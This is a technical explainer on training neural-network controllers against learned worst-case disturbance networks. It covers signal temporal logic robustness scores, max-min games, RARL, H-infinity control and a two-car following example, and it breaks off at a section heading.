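# Training a controller against a worst-case environment network, and what it can show about safety without proof

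## Controllers, disturbances and what counts as safe

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions. Controllers range from a simple thermostat to the more demanding software that keeps a car a steady distance behind the one in front. Control engineers have been interested in using neural networks as controllers since the late 1980s. One reason, given in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025), is that a network can represent a very complicated control law and still run fast on the small computers inside machines.

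A controller network often learns in simulation, and training under ordinary conditions can leave it unprepared for bad ones. One remedy is to train a second network, the adversary, to choose difficult conditions, such as the friction of a floor, a shove from the side or the braking of another car. The controller then practises on the conditions it handles worst. The adversary is trained to lower the same score that the controller is trained to raise (a min-max problem). This method can find failures that random testing would take far too long to find, but it cannot show that none remain. How much that matters depends on what "safe" means, and people use the word for controllers in at least three different ways.

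### One car following another

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) use a simple example in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Two cars drive along a straight road. The car in front, the leader, is part of the environment. The controller drives the car behind, the follower. It receives the speeds of both cars and the gap between them, and returns an acceleration.

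Control engineers call the physical system under control, or the equations that model it, the plant. Here the plant is the motion of the cars, meaning how their positions and speeds change given each car's acceleration. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds into the other. For example, the follower brakes, the gap widens, and the controller uses the wider gap to choose its next action. Safety is a property of this loop. Examining the network alone can't establish whether braking at 3 m/s² is the right output, because that depends on how the gap changes next.

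A disturbance is anything outside the controller's choice that affects the plant, such as the leader's acceleration in the example or a patch of ice. The disturbance set contains all the disturbances the environment can choose. Bortolussi and colleagues let the leader speed up or brake at up to 5 m/s², with its speed between 0 and 37 m/s. The set includes every pattern of braking and accelerating within those limits, even patterns that make no sense for a driver. A leader that hits a wall and stops almost instantly exceeds the braking limit, so no result for this disturbance set applies to that crash.

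A simulator is a program that plays the loop forward in small steps of time. At step t the controller supplies an action uₜ, the environment supplies a disturbance wₜ, and the program computes the next state from the present one:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

A trajectory is the list of states over 200 steps of 0.05 s, or ten seconds of driving. Suppose both cars start at the same speed, 4 m apart, and the leader brakes as hard as the limits permit while the follower holds its speed. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by 2.5t² metres, so it falls from 4 m to 2 m in about 0.9 s, or 18 steps.

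### Every trajectory, or the typical one

People who prove things about controllers use a strict definition of safety. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, start from a set of initial states, a set of admissible disturbances, a time horizon and a list of unsafe states. The loop avoids danger, in their sense, only if no trajectory from any of those initial states, under any of those disturbances, ever enters an unsafe state. (Their full definition also requires the loop to reach a goal.) Written out for the two cars:

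for every start s₀ in the initial set, and every sequence w₀, w₁, … from the disturbance set, the trajectory obeys the safety rule.

The definition also covers an adversary that watches the follower and reacts to it. As long as the controller and the plant are deterministic, whatever such an adversary does in a given run is some sequence from the disturbance set. But there are far too many sequences to test every one. Even if the leader is restricted to full braking, coasting or full acceleration at each of the 200 steps, there are 3²⁰⁰ sequences, which is more than 10⁹⁵.

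Most reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has a weaker goal because it optimises an average. This is true even of much of the work labelled "safe". The usual safety constraint there limits the expected cost of a run, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory" stays within the limit. For example, a follower that holds a gap of 6 m in 999 runs out of a thousand and hits the leader in the other has an average smallest gap of 5.994 m, which looks excellent despite the collision.

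Real comparisons show the same effect. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a method that constrained only the expected cost collided in 36% of runs, against 1.7% for the best method. The best method had an average cost of 1.52, while another method with a lower average cost of 1.17 did worse on a check of safety under bounded sensing errors.

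Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, address this problem by checking whether the average cost of the worst tenth of runs also stays within the safety budget. This is a much better test, but it still relies on an average. If one run in a thousand crashes, the other 99 runs in the worst tenth can keep that average within the budget.

### Rules about time, and a score for keeping them

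"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a computer to check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such rules exactly. A signal is any quantity that varies over time, such as the gap. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) credits STL to Maler and Nickovic, who published it in 2004. STL rules are built from comparisons of the form "this function of the state is at least zero", for example "gap minus 2 m is at least zero". Words such as "and", "not" and "until" join the comparisons into longer rules.

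What follows mainly uses two operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of a stated interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment or more. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. Two aircraft must always avoid being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A vehicle must eventually, within 100 seconds, come within 10 feet of its goal. One bad moment is enough to refute an "always" rule, but no finite run can refute an "eventually" rule that lacks a deadline, since the vehicle might still arrive later. With the deadline, a 100-second run is enough to show whether the vehicle met the rule.

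So far a trajectory either obeys a rule or breaks it. Donzé and Maler added a finer measure in 2010, the robustness score, which gives the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the rule. The calculation works from the inside out:

- A comparison "μ(s) is at least zero" scores μ(s), the margin itself.
- "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

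Take the rule "the gap is always between 2 and 10 m" and a trajectory with three recorded gaps.

| Gap | Margin above 2 m | Margin below 10 m | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.2 m | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The "always" score is the smallest number in the last column, so the trajectory scores 0.5. If the rule used "eventually" instead, the score would be 2.0. A fourth reading of 1.7 m would lower the "always" score to −0.3, where the minus sign means a violation. Conventions differ for a score of exactly zero. Tumova and colleagues count a margin of zero as satisfying a comparison, Bortolussi and colleagues do not, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a zero score as inconclusive.

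The 0.5 means that the trajectory would still obey the rule if each recorded gap changed by less than half a metre. The score also helps guide a search, because a drop from 1.2 to 0.5 shows that a change in the leader's driving has made things worse, whereas a pass-or-fail result stays the same until the first crash. One weakness is that only the worst moment counts, so a follower whose gap dips to 2.5 m once scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds. Corso and colleagues also warn that when a rule mixes quantities in different units, the one with the larger numbers can dominate the score.

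A controller's safety depends on the smallest score over all permitted starts and disturbances, not on the score of any one trajectory. If that minimum is positive, the controller is safe in the strict sense. Each simulated run gives an upper bound on this minimum. If a run scores 0.5, for example, the minimum is at most 0.5. A good adversary lowers this bound, and if the bound falls below zero, the adversary has found a real violation in the simulator. But no number of runs, by itself, supplies the lower bound needed to rule out a violation.

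In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) seek a controller that satisfies an STL rule from every initial state in a set, but they train on the average score over sampled initial states. They cap each score at 0.5 so that improving runs that already go well doesn't raise the average. If the average reaches the cap, the controller satisfies the rule from every sampled state, but not necessarily from the states between them. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their training cannot guarantee satisfaction, and they add a backup policy for when the network's predicted trajectory breaks the rule.

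### Three claims about a controller

The weakest safety claim is that someone looked for a failure and found none. Engineers call this search falsification, and they call a state or disturbance that produces a failure a counterexample. Corso and colleagues report that testers who work with simulators deem a system safe when an adequate exploration finds no failure, so "safe" in that literature can mean no more than this. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the word the same way but states that falsification gives no formal proof of correctness. A single counterexample shows that the simulated system is unsafe, but finding none may mean either that the controller is good or that the search was poor, for example because the adversary was badly trained.

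A stronger claim is that the failure rate is probably below some number. For aircraft, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. Statistical bounds can turn a count of random test runs into such a claim. He, Fan and colleagues argue that this is the right target for machines in complicated surroundings, because it tolerates failure in a few very rare situations and is therefore achievable even when a proof covering every situation is not feasible.

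I find the argument reasonable for weather or road surfaces.

Some disturbances have measurable frequencies, but a hostile opponent's actions do not. Bortolussi and colleagues present their leader as a stand-in for a cyber-attack, and there is no natural rate at which an attacker brakes at the worst possible moment. Recognising this difficulty, He and colleagues propose treating such variables as adversarial within limits set by laws and expert knowledge, so their approach again depends on a disturbance set.

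The strongest claim is that no failure is possible within a stated model. This requires a proof, which might, for example, enclose every state the loop can reach or use a certificate, a function whose checked properties imply safety. Akinwande and colleagues prove such a claim for a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The follower must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 times its speed behind the leader for five seconds, and their program takes half a second to verify that it does. The proof covers every start in a small box of positions and speeds, but only one manoeuvre by the leader, a fixed braking command of 2 m/s². It does not establish safety if the leader brakes harder.

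Whether a controller is found safe depends on the equations that model the cars as well as on the disturbances. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool, reports on a cruise controller of the same shape. With the lead car starting at 29 to 30 m/s, the tool found the loop safe under a linear model of the cars and unsafe under a nonlinear one, using the same network in both cases.

Neural controllers make this kind of proof hard because each neuron can switch between different behaviours and the loop applies the whole network again at every time step. Detailleur and colleagues note that even when the network has a single neuron, deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Verifiers therefore use cautious approximations, which can become too loose to give a conclusive result, as happened with Akinwande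 and colleagues' program on a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

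## The contest between controller and adversary

Training avoids the approximations that hold a verifier back. It needs only a simulator, a number that scores each run, and a rule for adjusting a network once the score is in. Write J(c, a) for the score when controller c runs against adversary a. Bortolussi and colleagues use the robustness score for J, while most other researchers use the total reward over a run. The problem is then to find

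max over c of [ min over a of J(c, a) ]

For each controller, the inner minimization finds the adversary that drives the score J lowest. The outer maximization then selects the controller with the highest of these worst-case scores. The adversary's reward is −J, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses.

J is usually an average over random starts and noise, so even a perfect solution would protect against the worst adversary only on average.

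### Who commits first

The order of max and min matters, as the game of matching pennies shows. The controller and the adversary each lay down a coin, and the controller scores +1 if the coins show the same side and −1 if they differ. If the controller goes first, the adversary lays the opposite side, so the max-min value is −1. If the adversary goes first, the controller copies it, so the min-max value is +1.

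In this game, as in any other, max-min cannot exceed min-max. For any controller c and adversary a, the worst score of c is at most J(c, a), because a is one of the adversaries c might meet. The best score available against a is at least J(c, a), because c is one of the possible replies. So the worst score of c cannot exceed the best score against a. This holds for every pair, including the controller with the highest worst score, which is max-min, and the adversary that allows the lowest best score, which is min-max.

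Robust safety needs the max-min order, in which the adversary replies to a fixed controller. A manufacturer ships the software before the car meets ice or other drivers. The min-max value shows only whether each disturbance has some controller that copes with it, which is an easier condition to meet. In matching pennies, each side of the coin has such a controller, but no single controller copes with both.

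The follower car's controller commits first to a rule for braking, but during the run it still measures the gap and reacts to what the leader does. It cannot change that rule after learning which adversary it faces.

If both players toss their coins, the expected score is 0 and neither can improve it by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Tossing closes the gap between −1 and +1, but it doesn't make the controller safe in the strict sense, which requires it to win every run, because it still loses half of them.

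Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Against one fixed adversary, the robot can learn to cancel the wind it expects at each point, and it may lose its balance when that wind disappears. It never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side. They point out that an equilibrium without randomising need not exist in the game between controller and adversary, although most earlier work trained one controller against one adversary as if it did.

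### Model error as an opponent

The idea of treating the environment as an opponent comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory concerned with models that are wrong. Suppose a designer's model of a pendulum has the wrong mass. The real pendulum then accelerates a little differently from the modelled one, and the difference has the same effect as an extra push on the modelled pendulum. As Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain, such pushes can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of random noise may fail. H-infinity design limits how much a disturbance of any pattern can matter:

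worst-case gain² = the largest possible value of (total squared error ÷ total squared disturbance)

The "error" here is whatever the designer wants to keep small, such as the pendulum's angle from upright. By the small-gain theorem, if the loop's worst-case gain is at most γ, the loop stays stable under any model error that is itself stable and has a gain below 1/γ. If γ = 2, for example, the loop stays stable under any such model error with a gain below one half.

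Finding a controller that meets the limit is a game. The controller tries to minimise, and the disturbance to maximise, the total over time of

(error² − γ² × disturbance²)

The second term penalizes the opponent for every push. If the pendulum starts at rest and the controller keeps the total at or below zero against every possible disturbance, the squared error never exceeds γ² times the squared disturbance, which is the required limit. A smaller γ reduces this penalty, and below some value of γ no controller can meet the limit.

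Morimoto and Doya turned this game into a learning method with three parts. An actor chooses the control, a disturber chooses the push, and a critic estimates the score still to come. When the score differs from the critic's estimate, the method adjusts the actor to raise the score and the disturber to lower it. On a pendulum near upright, where the equations are almost linear and engineers can compute the exact answer, the actor and the disturber almost converged to that answer. In a harder test, the controller had to swing a hanging pendulum up and hold it upright. Both the robust controller and an ordinary one learned to do this with a weight of 1.0 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. When Morimoto and Doya raised the weight to 3.0 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded.

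Operations researchers developed a parallel theory for problems with discrete states. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces each list of probabilities with a set of possible lists, and the environment picks the one that is worst for the controller. Suppose a robot can cross a floor quickly, for a reward of 10 if it stays upright and 0 if it slips, or slowly, for a certain reward of 7. If the best estimate of the probability of staying upright is 0.8, the quick crossing has an expected reward of 8 and looks better. If the designer knows only that the probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the quick crossing's expected reward is 6 in the worst case, so the robust choice is to cross slowly.

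When the contest lasts several steps, the calculation works backwards from the last step and makes this comparison at every state. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) credits Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with solving problems of this kind for a fixed number of steps. The method suits small tables of states. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list them all, and researchers use approximations such as neural networks.

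### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto and colleagues brought the game to deep neural networks, under a name that later papers shorten to RARL. They argued that nobody can list every way in which a simulator differs from the world, but that extra forces can stand in for many of the differences. High friction, for instance, acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. Their procedure alternates:

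1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary, run simulations, and update the controller several times to raise the reward.
3. Freeze the controller, run more simulations, and update the adversary several times to lower the reward.
4. Return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a controller could otherwise overfit to one set of pushes. Pinto and colleagues tried the method on five standard simulated tasks and compared it with the same training method without an adversary. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary training on such tasks is erratic, so they trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The last two columns below give the average reward of each method's best policy.

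| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer, a chain of three links | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

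These scores come from runs without any disturbance. RARL's best policy scored higher on two tasks and slightly lower on two. RARL's average score over all 50 policies was higher on all four of the harder tasks, so part of the benefit was that training failed less often.

Pinto and colleagues then froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's controllers were more robust, as expected, because they had trained against that kind of adversary. The more informative tests changed the body's mass, the friction, or both, because the adversary in training had only applied forces. RARL's controllers earned more reward at most combinations of mass and friction, which is good evidence that training against forces also helps with other errors in the model. But the tests covered only a sample of masses and frictions, and none of these experiments establishes a worst case.

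The adversaries also learned sensible attacks. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, forcing the cart to speed up further or drop the pole. Pushing backwards would have been less effective, because the controller could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

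Pinto and colleagues cite earlier theory on which max-min and min-max coincide for their game, so the order of play does not change the game's value. That equality relies on players who can randomise freely. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the networks in common use cannot, because they output one action with some noise around it and can't represent "hard north or hard south, with equal chances". *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) contrasts RARL's simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower replies. The Stackelberg form matches what robust safety requires. Zhang, Hu and Başar found in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that RARL's alternating updates can be unstable even in linear systems.

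### What the adversary may change

The designer chooses what the adversary controls, how large its disturbances can be and how quickly they can change. These choices define the disturbance set, and the controller learns to handle disturbances outside it only by chance.

Forces are the simplest thing to let the adversary control. It can also control physical parameters such as mass and friction. If it sets the friction once per run, the controller practises on a range of floors. If it can reset the friction at every step, the controller may also face a floor that becomes slippery exactly when the foot lands. The second adversary can still do everything the first can, so the controller's worst score can only stay the same or fall, and the designer may be sacrificing performance to protect against something that never happens.

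The adversary can also choose the starting state once before the run begins. Attacks on observations differ from all of these because they corrupt the controller's measurements without altering the plant. A car with a faulty distance sensor may be in no danger until the controller acts on the false reading.

Some methods let the adversary interfere with the controller's actions. Vinitsky and colleagues use an adversary that adds a limited amount to each action. This needs no access to the inside of the simulator, but they note that the adversary cannot reproduce large changes in friction or in the mass of a joint. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues have the controller and the adversary alternate, each driving a simulated racing car for several steps at a time. They reason that one bad action seldom endangers a car, so the adversary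 needs several in a row to cause an accident.

Other agents are the hardest part of the environment to describe. Simple limits, like those on the leader car's speed and braking, allow unrealistic driving. A tighter set of allowed behaviours requires a model of how people drive, and that model may leave out the unusual behaviour that causes crashes.

### Too weak, too strong, or unlike anything real

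RARL is the same as ordinary training when the adversary can apply no force, and no controller can succeed if the force is too large. Suppose two cars travel 4 m apart at 30 m/s, the follower can brake at 5 m/s², and the designer lets the leader brake at 50 m/s². The leader stops in 9 m and the follower needs 90 m. Every controller crashes, so the training signal does little to distinguish better controllers from worse ones. Pinto and colleagues report that very large forces make learning unstable.

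How strong an adversary is also depends on the controller's skill. Pan and colleagues found that the controller earned no reward if the adversary was present from the start of training, so they let the controller learn to drive alone first and added the adversary later.

An alternative is to drop the adversary and vary the conditions at random, which robotics researchers call domain randomisation. The designer picks ranges for properties such as friction and mass, draws new values for each run, and trains the controller for the best average score. This is simpler and has no adversary that could overpower the controller, but a controller can have a high average and still fail badly in some conditions. Suppose one controller scores 10 on nine floors and −5 on the tenth, while another scores 7 on all ten. Random training favours the first because its average is 8.5 rather than 7, while max-min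 training favours the second because its worst score is 7 rather than −5.

Random variation can also miss rare combinations. In the two-car example, the leader closes a 4 m gap to 2 m by braking fully for 18 steps. If a random tester picks full braking, coasting or full acceleration at each step, it brakes fully for the first 18 steps in about one run in 387 million. If it picks once for the whole run, it does so in one run in three. A designer who guesses the right kind of randomness may therefore not need an adversary to find this failure, and the case for a learned adversary is strongest where nobody can guess it.

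In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) compare controllers on a single pendulum on a cart, where lower cost is better. When they varied the masses, the controller trained on random masses had a worst-case cost of 11.78, against 21.85 for RARL. Under a strong, steady sideways force the result reversed, with costs of 53.59 for the random-mass controller and 28.48 for RARL. Each controller did better on the kind of change it was trained on, so neither result supports a general claim that one method is more robust.

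### Keeping the adversary within bounds

Lee and Lee also propose a way to restrain the adversary without setting a penalty by hand. In RARL the adversary gains from any increase in cost, however much force it takes, and so tends towards the largest pushes available. Lee and Lee score it instead on

total cost ÷ total squared disturbance

Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator of this ratio, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. Using the ratio does not change the direction of the controller's updates for a fixed adversary. It affects the controller indirectly, by changing the disturbances the controller trains on.

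The results depend on the task. On a double pendulum, which is much harder to balance than a single one, Lee and Lee trained each method from 20 random starting points and then applied a steady sideways force. At force 4, their controller had a cost of 2.63, against 5.13 for the next best method, RARL. The pendulum fell in 8% of runs with their controller and in 54% to 100% with the five rival methods. At force 6, above the training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of runs with their controller and in 87% to 100% with the rivals. On the single pendulum, RARL did better without any disturbance, with a cost of 0.59 against 1.91 for Lee and Lee's controller, which came third of six under the largest force.

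The ratio resembles the worst-case gain of H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee state that it does not provide the same guarantee. H-infinity control takes the largest ratio over all disturbances, whereas their method computes the ratio for the one adversary it trained. Their test force was also fixed in advance, so the test did not search for each controller's weak point.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that keeps the adversary close to realistic traffic behaviour. For each scene, a network trained on recorded traffic proposes several paths for the surrounding cars, and a quick geometric calculation estimates the return J that the driving controller would earn against each one. ADV-0 then picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), which favours paths with a low estimated return. It also updates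 the network to propose such paths more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original traffic model.

The temperature τ sets how strongly a path's damage affects its probability. If two paths differ by 0.5 in estimated return, a temperature of 0.1 makes the more damaging one about 148 times as likely, while 5 makes it only 1.1 times as likely. In the experiments, 0.1 worked best. Values near zero overwhelmed the controller early in training, and a value of 5 made the method behave like random variation.

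The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms. CAT is an earlier adversarial method, and the last column averages five kinds of test traffic.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's adversary | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0 with a fixed path network | 16.7 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
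| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 32.0 |

Adversarial training helped even in ordinary recorded traffic with no adversary. Even the best controllers still crashed in about one in six of those runs, so the results compare training methods and provide little evidence of whether the controllers are fit for real roads.

The ADV-0 work includes a theorem that the expected return in real traffic is at least the return against the adversary, minus a term that grows with the adversary's distance from the traffic model. The theorem assumes that real traffic also lies close to that model. The subtracted term is large. It equals the highest possible return times γ√2/(1 − γ) times the square root of the distance, where γ here is the discount that training applies to each later step. At a common discount of 0.99, γ√2/(1 − γ) is about 140, so the distance must fall below about 0.00005 before the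 subtracted term is smaller than the highest possible return. The theorem also concerns an average return, so it could not rule out crashes even if the subtracted term were small.

Aircraft engineers can sometimes set the adversary's limits from measurements. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) train a controller to steer a 4.9 kg uncrewed aircraft along a looping path in simulated wind. Their adversary alters six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. They use flight data to limit how far each coefficient can move and how much it can change in one 0.04 s step. For comparison, they train other controllers on random changes within the same limits. They train four controllers of each kind and fly each one 1,000 times against a separate adversary.

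| Training | Average path error, 100 rounds | Average path error, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 4.76 m | 4.94 m |
| Adversary | 5.83 m | 4.21 m |

The controllers trained against the adversary were the worst in the study after 100 rounds but the best after 500. At 500 rounds, all four had smaller average errors than any of the four controllers given random training for the same number of rounds. Stopping at 100 rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion. However, four controllers of each kind is a small sample, and the aircraft flew only in simulation.

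In that comparison, Marquis and colleagues used a test adversary trained against a different, conventional controller, so that no learned controller would face an opponent tailored to it. This makes the comparison fair, but the errors in the table are not worst cases for the controllers listed. The max-min objective requires a separate worst-case adversary for each controller.

### The price of robustness

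A controller designed for the worst case may perform less well under ordinary conditions. This trade-off can be calculated for linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance. In one example, the state is a single number x, and the controller's task is to keep it near zero. Each step adds the disturbance w and the control u to x, and incurs a penalty of x² + u². The controller uses u = −kx, so k determines how strongly it corrects.

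If w is random noise with a variance of 1, the long-run cost per step is (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)). When k is between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance for its size is a steady push. A push of 1 holds x at 1/k, where each step costs 1 + 1/k².

| Correction k | Cost under random noise | Cost under a steady push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first row is the best controller for noise, and the last is the best for the worst case. Moving from 0.62 to 0.80 cuts the worst-case cost by 29% and raises the everyday cost by less than 6%. Moving from 0.80 to 1.00 gives less added protection for a larger rise in everyday cost, cutting the worst-case cost by a further 22% and raising the everyday cost by 17%.

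In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove limits on how much performance a controller gives up for robustness in linear systems with any number of dimensions. The disturbance combines random noise with input from an adversary that sees everything up to the present step. As in the H-infinity game, the adversary incurs a penalty of γ² times its squared disturbance, so a larger γ means a weaker adversary. They show that the adversary's exact best response is a fixed matrix times the next state that would occur without its input.

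They then bound the robust controller's extra cost under ordinary conditions from above and below. When γ is large, both bounds shrink with its fourth power, so doubling γ cuts them about sixteenfold. The upper bound is larger when some part of the state is hard to steer with the controls. The lower bound is larger when disturbances can easily move the state of the ordinary closed loop. The extra cost therefore depends on the plant, and for some plants no robust design can avoid a high one.

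Lee and colleagues also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. The ordinary controller did best under pure random noise, with the robust one close behind. The robust controller did best under the worst-case adversary and when the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, a mild change that a designer might expect.

The theorem compares the robust controller with the best possible ordinary one, and ordinary neural training often falls well short of that. It is therefore consistent with Pinto and colleagues' finding that training with an adversary often improved performance even without any disturbance. On Lee and Lee's double pendulum, ordinary training left a cost about 30 times that of their adversarial method when nothing disturbed the pendulum, so it was far from the best possible controller. On their single pendulum, ordinary training did well, with a cost of 0.61. The adversarial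 controller's cost there was 1.91, and that increase looks much more like the loss of undisturbed performance that the linear theory predicts.

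## A worked case: an attacker and a defender trained on temporal-logic safety rules

Bortolussi and colleagues train two networks against each other, an adversary they call the attacker and a controller they call the defender, using the robustness score of a safety rule as the objective. The networks are tiny and the physics is simple, so the effect of each design choice is easy to see. The arrangement comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In their version, one network produces fake images and the other learns to tell them from real ones.

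### Two networks in one simulator

At each time step, the defender takes as input the part of the state it can observe and outputs a control action. The attacker takes as input what the environment can observe and outputs the disturbance, which in the two-car example is the leader's acceleration. The two networks can receive different observations, so a designer can study an attacker that has more or less information than the defender.

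The attacker also receives random noise as input, so it can respond to the same situation in different ways. It could, for example, brake hard when the noise is positive and accelerate hard when it is negative. Vinitsky and colleagues noted that ordinary policy networks cannot represent this kind of mixed attack. But the score does not reward variety, so if braking always hurts the defender most, training pushes the attacker towards braking whatever the noise.

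One training run goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random starting state from a fixed range.
2. Each network reads its observations and outputs an action.
3. The simulator uses both actions to compute the state 0.05 s later.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the run is 40 steps, or two seconds, long.
5. The program scores the trajectory.

Neither network has any memory of earlier steps. For a rule such as "the gap is always between 2 and 10 m", the follower can choose its action from the present speeds and gap alone. A controller following the rule "visit region A before region B" would need memory, because the right move depends on whether it has already visited A. Leung and Pavone (2022) give their controller a network with memory for this reason in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

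### A score made of short windows

Bortolussi and colleagues do not score the run as a whole. Their rule covers only 10 steps, or half a second. The program slides a window of that length along the trajectory, computes the robustness score inside each window, and adds up the results:

J = R(steps 0 to 9) + R(steps 1 to 10) + … + R(steps 30 to 39)

A run of 40 steps has 31 such windows.

Bortolussi and colleagues considered using a single "always" rule for all 40 steps instead, but found it too rigid, because it would penalize a controller for the good parts of a run as well as the small part where it did badly. Suppose the margin is 3 m for 36 steps and −0.5 m for the other four. The score is −0.5, and it would still be −0.5 if the margin in the 36 good steps fell to 0.1 m, so training would get no signal from most of the run.

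Other researchers have met the same difficulty. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) proposes a score for "eventually" rules that accumulates over every moment when the condition holds. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues faced a more basic problem in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). Their learning method needs a reward after every action and maximises the sum of those rewards, but a minimum over time is not a sum and isn't known until the run ends. They therefore gave the learner a short stretch of recent history and a reward at each step.

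*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) still trains robots on the scores of short rules over a rolling window, because these give frequent feedback. For long rules, it uses a separate monitor that gives a one-time reward whenever the robot completes a new stage of the rule. Bortolussi and colleagues have no such monitor during training, so any behaviour that matters over more than half a second affects the defender only through the sum.

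A controller often has to obey several rules at once. Bortolussi and colleagues score each rule separately, rescale the quantities so that metres and radians are comparable, and take a weighted average. Unlike the usual "and", an average lets a good score on one rule cancel a violation of another. If a pole's angle scores 0.6 and the cart's distance from its target scores −0.2, equal weights give 0.2, which looks safe even though the distance rule is violated.

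### Learning through the physics

RARL's networks learn by trial and reward, without using the simulator's equations. Bortolussi and colleagues instead use a simulator whose equations a program can differentiate. The program calculates how a small change in any weight of either network would change J, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, extended through the equations of motion.

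In the car example, suppose the follower brakes 1 m/s² harder for one step. It then travels 0.05 m/s slower than it would have, so one second later the gap is about 0.05 m wider. If the gap is at its smallest for some window at that moment, the window's score rises by about 0.05. Backpropagation adds up such effects over all the later windows and traces them back to the weights that produced the braking. The attacker's gradient comes from the same calculation with the sign reversed.

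A method that learns by trial and reward would have to estimate this direction from many noisy runs. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, also differentiate through both the simulator and the temporal-logic score, and note that exact gradients often make the search much faster. To compute them, the designer needs equations for everything in the loop. A commercial driving simulator with traffic lights and scripted pedestrians usually doesn't provide these gradients.

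Training alternates between the attacker and the defender, as in RARL, with two defender updates for each attacker update. Bortolussi and colleagues use networks with one or two layers of 10 neurons each and train for 500 or 1,000 steps in total. A network with three inputs, two layers of 10 neurons and one output has only 161 parameters.

Bortolussi and colleagues report that the number of updates each network receives strongly affects the result, since the attacker must be strong enough to cause trouble without preventing the defender from learning at all. They chose these settings by hand, and suggest that a program could choose them instead by maximising the percentage of safe runs. If those runs are against the trained attacker, however, the program could raise the percentage by choosing settings that produce a poor attacker.

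### Balancing a pole while following a target

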